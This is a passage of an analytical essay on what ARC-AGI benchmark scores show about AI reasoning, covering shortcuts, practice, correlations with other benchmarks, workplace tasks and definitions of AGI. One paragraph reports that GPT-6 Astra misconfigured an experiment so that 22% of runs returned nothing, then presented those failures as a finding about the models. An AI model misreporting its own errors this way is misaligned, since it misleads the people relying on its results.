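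That percentage probably understates problems with reasoning. The researchers assigned each failure to the earliest mistake, so a model that misread a picture and would also have missed the rule counted only as a failure of perception. Even with descriptions, GPT-4o failed four-fifths of the Mini-ARC puzzles. The objection also applies less directly to ARC's official scores, because ARC Prize gives models digits instead of pictures. A model that reads digits can't mistake a colour, but it has to work out which cells are above one another, which people see at a glance. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that perception was not what held models back in the third version, since Opus 4.6 almost completed one game once it had a suitable harness, but one game is little evidence for such a general claim.

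The network that Hu trained to treat grids as pictures shows how much built-in knowledge of space can help. It has only 18 million weights, and a basic version scored about 27% on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles. The score rose to 54.5% after changes that made the network more likely to use two-dimensional positions and to treat a shape as the same when it moves or gets bigger. Combining several networks raised the score to 60.4%, close to the human average of 60.2%.

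In one way this makes the comparison with people fairer, since they also start with such knowledge. But the network had also trained on about 400,000 pairs of grids, most of them computer-generated variations of the public training puzzles, and it can only transform grids. A system can therefore reach an average human score on ARC-AGI-1 without general intelligence. The same network scored only 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2, so its training helped much less with harder puzzles.

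### Does practice explain the scores?

The strongest evidence against the suspicion that high scores come from practice is GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize designed the hidden games to be unlike the 25 public ones, and the model still got nearly full marks. A model fitted only to the public games should have failed.

As with puzzles, a developer could still have made similar games and trained a model on them, because a game records when the player has won. This would prepare the model to explore unfamiliar grids and guess at goals. But the developer would not know what the hidden games contained, so the model would still have to work out their rules for itself.

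Learning to solve a very broad family of puzzles may itself also be a fairly general ability. Today's models solve hundreds of puzzles with different rules, which is much wider generalisation than any game champion showed. DQN, for example, failed on a second version of *Freeway*. Practice still lowers the credit a system deserves under Chollet's definition, but some real generalisation remains unless the practice puzzles covered the hidden ones almost completely.

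On this evidence, practice and shortcuts probably both contributed to ARC scores, but neither seems to explain them entirely. The newest commercial models in the detailed studies are GPT-5.4 and its contemporaries, which scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. The shortcuts those studies found may therefore be less common in newer models that score above 95%.

### Experiments that could settle it

*A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) recommends changing a puzzle's irrelevant features, complexity or size while keeping its rule. Researchers could combine this with other tests that should come out differently depending on how models solve the puzzles:

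| Experiment | If models find the intended rules | If they rely on shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Change the symbols, colours or size of the grids | Scores hardly change | Scores fall sharply |
| Give each puzzle many test inputs, with several attempts at each | Errors look like random slips and mostly disappear | The same kinds of input keep failing |
| Give people and models new puzzles built on unusual ideas | Models' scores fall about as much as people's | Models' scores fall much more |
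| Alter the numbers inside a model that represent an operation | The model carries out a different operation | Its answers hardly change, or change erratically |

None of these would show how much practice a model had needed. To find out, a developer would have to train two copies of the same model, one with ARC-like puzzles and one without, and compare them on hidden puzzles. ARC Prize ran a similar comparison with the small network HRM. Only the companies that make the leading commercial models could run this experiment on them, because nobody else can take the puzzles out of the training data.

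## What does an ARC score predict about other abilities?

Psychologists check an intelligence test by comparing people's scores with how well they do at things outside the test, such as school or a job. If high scorers tend to do better there too, the test has predictive validity. A driving test only has to predict how well someone drives, but a test of general ability should predict performance on almost any task. Chollet had not yet checked ARC's predictive validity when he published it in 2019.

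An ARC score could help predict a model's other abilities without implying the same abilities that it would in a person. For example, it might help a customer choose the better of two models for programming, even if a model that solves as many puzzles as a person can't do most of what that person can.

### Do good models do well at everything?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists' notion of general intelligence rests on these correlations. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for the same pattern in the scores of 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks. Among eight of the benchmarks, all 28 pairs correlated positively.

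*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two earlier studies that also found positive correlations between tasks but explained them differently. One, of 29 language models, found an average correlation of .56 and explained the results with separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The other found an average correlation of .73 and a single general factor that accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in scores.

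Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how 15 benchmarks rank AI models. The typical rank correlation between two benchmarks was .73, where 1 means they put the models in exactly the same order. It was .79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and still .68 for benchmarks of different kinds.

Correlations like these are easy to get when the models were released years apart. Among children aged four to sixteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Epoch gives the example of a benchmark with results for models ranging from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

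Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* considers two explanations for why models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers improve each one separately because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. A single weighted sum of scores captures about half the variation, but Epoch also found a second, weaker pattern in which Claude models were relatively good at carrying out tasks on a computer and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. This fits what Anthropic was thought to be prioritising, and Epoch takes it as slight evidence for the contingent world. In that world, a higher ARC score would go with other improvements only as long as developers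 kept working on those too.

### How closely does ARC follow the other benchmarks?

Direct comparisons are few and small. *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (2025) tested how well models understand humour and found a rank correlation of .65 with ARC-AGI. The correlation rose to .94 without OpenAI's o-series models, some of whose ARC scores came from versions trained on ARC puzzles. That rise would be expected if the training had raised their ARC scores without helping them understand jokes. But judging by the published significance levels, only six models were left, so a correlation of .94 means the two rankings differ only in the order of one neighbouring pair. Two random rankings would agree that well less than 1% of the time, but the researchers also ran the comparison with all the models and found a much weaker link.

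*On the Measure of a Model* reaches the opposite conclusion. It compares ARC scores with LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and finds that models with higher ARC scores often do no better there. The paper reports a similar mismatch with tests of science, programming and finding particular items in a text. The LMArena result doesn't count much against ARC, since people may vote for a friendly or well-laid-out answer to an easy question. The other mismatches matter more because those tests have right answers.

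Some of the disagreement may come from the ARC scores. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) argues that the o3 preview's 88% is not comparable with earlier competition scores, because the preview used vastly more computing. Comparisons that mix such scores partly reflect how much computing each developer used.

Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are among its 59 inputs, so a high correlation between either test and the index would be partly circular. ARC-AGI-3 is not an input, so it offers a cleaner comparison. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162 on the index and GPT-6 Astra scored 166. That four-point gain is a fifth of the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130, and GPT-5, at 150. In the eight weeks between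 the two models, OpenAI's best score on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

The models improved on both measures, but anyone who used the ARC-AGI-3 result to predict Astra's improvement at other things would have guessed far too high. The scoring probably exaggerates such jumps because a player that gets stuck on an early level earns almost nothing. Astra also trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering, 164 to 167.

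### Did ARC detect the arrival of reasoning models?

ARC Prize claims instead that its tests detected important changes in AI as they happened. *ARC-AGI-3* calls ARC-AGI-1 "the only benchmark to precisely identify" the arrival of fluid reasoning in leading models. The paper also credits the first two versions of the test with signalling the advances that made coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex useful.

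The first claim has considerable support, because years of scaling up language models had done little for ARC-AGI-1 scores before o3 did well on the test. But "only" is too strong, because there had been another clear sign of something new three months before the o3 result. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems in a difficult school mathematics contest, compared with 12% for GPT-4o.

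The claim about coding agents is weaker. ARC-AGI-2 scores and the usefulness of coding agents rose together in 2025, and both depend on a model that can try something, check it and revise it. But ARC Prize drew this connection in April 2026, when the coding tools were already successful, and many other benchmarks had risen over the same period. A proper test of the claim would require stating in advance what a given ARC score implies about programming.

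In December 2025, ARC Prize used its own results and those of mathematics and programming contests to forecast that AI could reliably automate a field if the model knew enough about it and its answers could be checked. The mathematical results of 2026 fit this forecast well, since mathematics has an enormous literature and a computer can check a formal proof.

### A solved conjecture and a score of 7.8%

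Anyone who used GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score to predict its mathematical ability would have badly underestimated it. OpenAI reports that Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had worked on since the 1970s. The conjecture states that in any network of points joined by lines, if no single line is the only connection between two parts of the network, there is a set of closed loops such that every line lies on exactly two of them. In a cube, the outlines of the six faces are such a set, because every edge borders two faces.

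The same model scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. This was partly because of the harness, but even with better memory, Sol did worse on the public games than OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester. Hardly anyone would expect a person who had settled a famous conjecture to be worse than average at learning a simple game.

Sol also won a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a strategy game released after its training data ended, so its weakness wasn't with games in general. It could, however, have read a great deal about the first *Slay the Spire*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that leading models went from struggling with the series to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty within six months.

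A likelier explanation is that mathematics lets a model use strengths that ARC Prize designed its test not to reward. A model working on a conjecture can draw on what it learned in training about similar problems, and it can abandon failed attempts without penalty. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, little of what it learned applies and every wasted action lowers the score. ARC Prize had good reasons for this design, but it makes a low score poor evidence that a model will fail at a hard problem in a field its training covered well.

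### Full marks on the games, but not at work

High scores are also limited as predictors. In autumn 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Graders applied the standards they use for colleagues, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led the first round with 65%, but that every piece of work would have been rejected or sent back if a person had submitted it.

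A second round included newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. The two leading models compare as follows:

| Test | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 93.8% | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | 97.7% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 81.2% | 70.3% |
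| Epoch's staff tasks | 82% | 65% |

Astra is slightly ahead on the two ARC measures where both models are near full marks, but 17 points behind on office work. The Standard harness ranks the models in the same order as Epoch's tasks. That may be a coincidence, because two rankings of two models would match half the time by chance.

In the first round, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's charts and had to design a graphic in the same style, but the result was cluttered. ARC also requires inferring a pattern from examples, but a solver can check its rule against them, while a model has no such test for whether a chart looks like Epoch's.

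In another task, Astra ran an experiment on other models but limited them to too little output text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models. A mistake like this would have been easier to notice in an ARC-AGI-3 game, because a player with a wrong theory soon finds that it can't finish the level.

Epoch's results don't show that the models lack an ability that ordinary people have. ARC Prize compares models with members of the public, while Epoch compares them with its own skilled employees. Without training, most people who completed ARC-AGI-3 games in San Francisco would presumably also fail to produce research that Epoch would accept. A fairer comparison would measure how much a new employee and a model each improved over several weeks with the same instructions and feedback.

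### Why a new test starts with a large gap

Epoch removed one basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt. This was sensible, but it made it more likely that the models would fail every remaining task. ARC has a similar selection effect on a larger scale. ARC Prize selects and designs its tasks to be hard for AI systems "yet easy for humans", as Chollet and colleagues describe them.

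The choice of tasks for a test can create a large gap between equally able test-takers. Suppose a person and a model each solve 60% of 1,000 tasks, and their failures are unrelated. If a designer keeps only the tasks that the person solved and the model failed, about 240 will remain, and the person will score 100% on them and the model 0%. Keeping only the tasks that the model solved and the person failed would leave about 240 others and reverse the scores. If a second model also solves 60% of the original tasks, but its failures are unrelated to those of the person and the first model, it will score about 60% on the first test. This will look like a large improvement over the first model's 0%, although the two models are equally good on the original tasks.

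The real selection was less extreme. ARC Prize chose a format that it expected AI to find hard, but *ARC-AGI-3* doesn't describe later removing games because a leading model had solved them. At launch, models from four companies scored below 1% across all 55 semi-private games, which would be very unlikely if their failures were unrelated. The models did share a weakness, but the launch scores weren't enough to identify its cause.

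In July 2026, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* raised the possibility that the low scores were "just a fleeting artifact" that would disappear once models had better memory or got better at games with unknown rules. Both changes seem to have contributed to Astra's result that September.

A large gap at launch has also been a poor predictor of how long the gap would last. The o3 preview passed 85% on ARC-AGI-1 about five years after the benchmark's launch. A model reached the same level on ARC-AGI-2 within fifteen months and, with the Provider Adapter, on ARC-AGI-3 in just over five months. Epoch suspects that selection affects benchmarks generally, because those that leading models do badly on attract the most attention.

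### Is this AGI?

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Latent Space reported that Greg Brockman had said AGI had arrived. ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human does. It repeated that a perfect score on a test as tightly bounded as ARC-AGI would not be "proof of achieving AGI".

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. This leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most whole jobs. He considers Fable 5.2 only "almost" AGI by this definition, because it still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks.

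ARC Prize openly replaces each version of its test once machines solve it, which critics can call moving the goalposts. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the aim as measuring the "residual gap" between AI and human-level intelligence, and calls that gap "definitionally a moving target". Chollet said in December 2024 that the process would end with AGI, which will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI.

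This is a fair answer to the charge of moving the goalposts, because Chollet and ARC Prize stated their standard before models met it on any particular version. It would be unfair only if ARC Prize held low scores against a system but gave no credit for high ones, and it called Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization".

Chollet's standard is awkward in two ways. A system that failed at a single kind of task that people find easy would not count as AGI, however many other things it did better than any person. And nobody can prove that such tasks have run out, only that designers have stopped finding them.

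Designers already seem to have more trouble finding tasks that are easy for people but hard for machines. People could solve many ARC-AGI-1 puzzles almost at a glance, but most of their attempts to complete the public ARC-AGI-3 games failed. If ARC Prize has to make its tests harder for people to make them hard for machines, the gap between the two is closing in the way Chollet's standard requires.

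### ARC-AGI-4

ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, according to Faisal. It is meant to measure an "invention gap", with tasks that require coming up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. ARC Prize has also said it is considering how to test whether AI systems can improve themselves.

AI's mathematical results in 2026 make invention hard to define. AI systems produced proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Faisal reports that ARC Prize regards these as examples of AI working exhaustively through problems that people had already formalised, using the same planning, memory and exploration that ARC-AGI-3 requires. Finding a new problem, or a new way of seeing one, may be a separate ability. Some independent evidence suggests that models are still weak at this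 sort of work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers "No", based on early results from a test called InnovationEval.

Scoring will be difficult too. In every earlier version of ARC, a computer could check for a correct grid or a completed level, but it can't easily tell whether a new idea is good. If ARC Prize keeps its rule that at least two members of the public must solve each task, the inventions will have to be small enough for an ordinary person to come up with in one session. If it recruits specialists instead, a model could fail the test and still have every ability that most people have.
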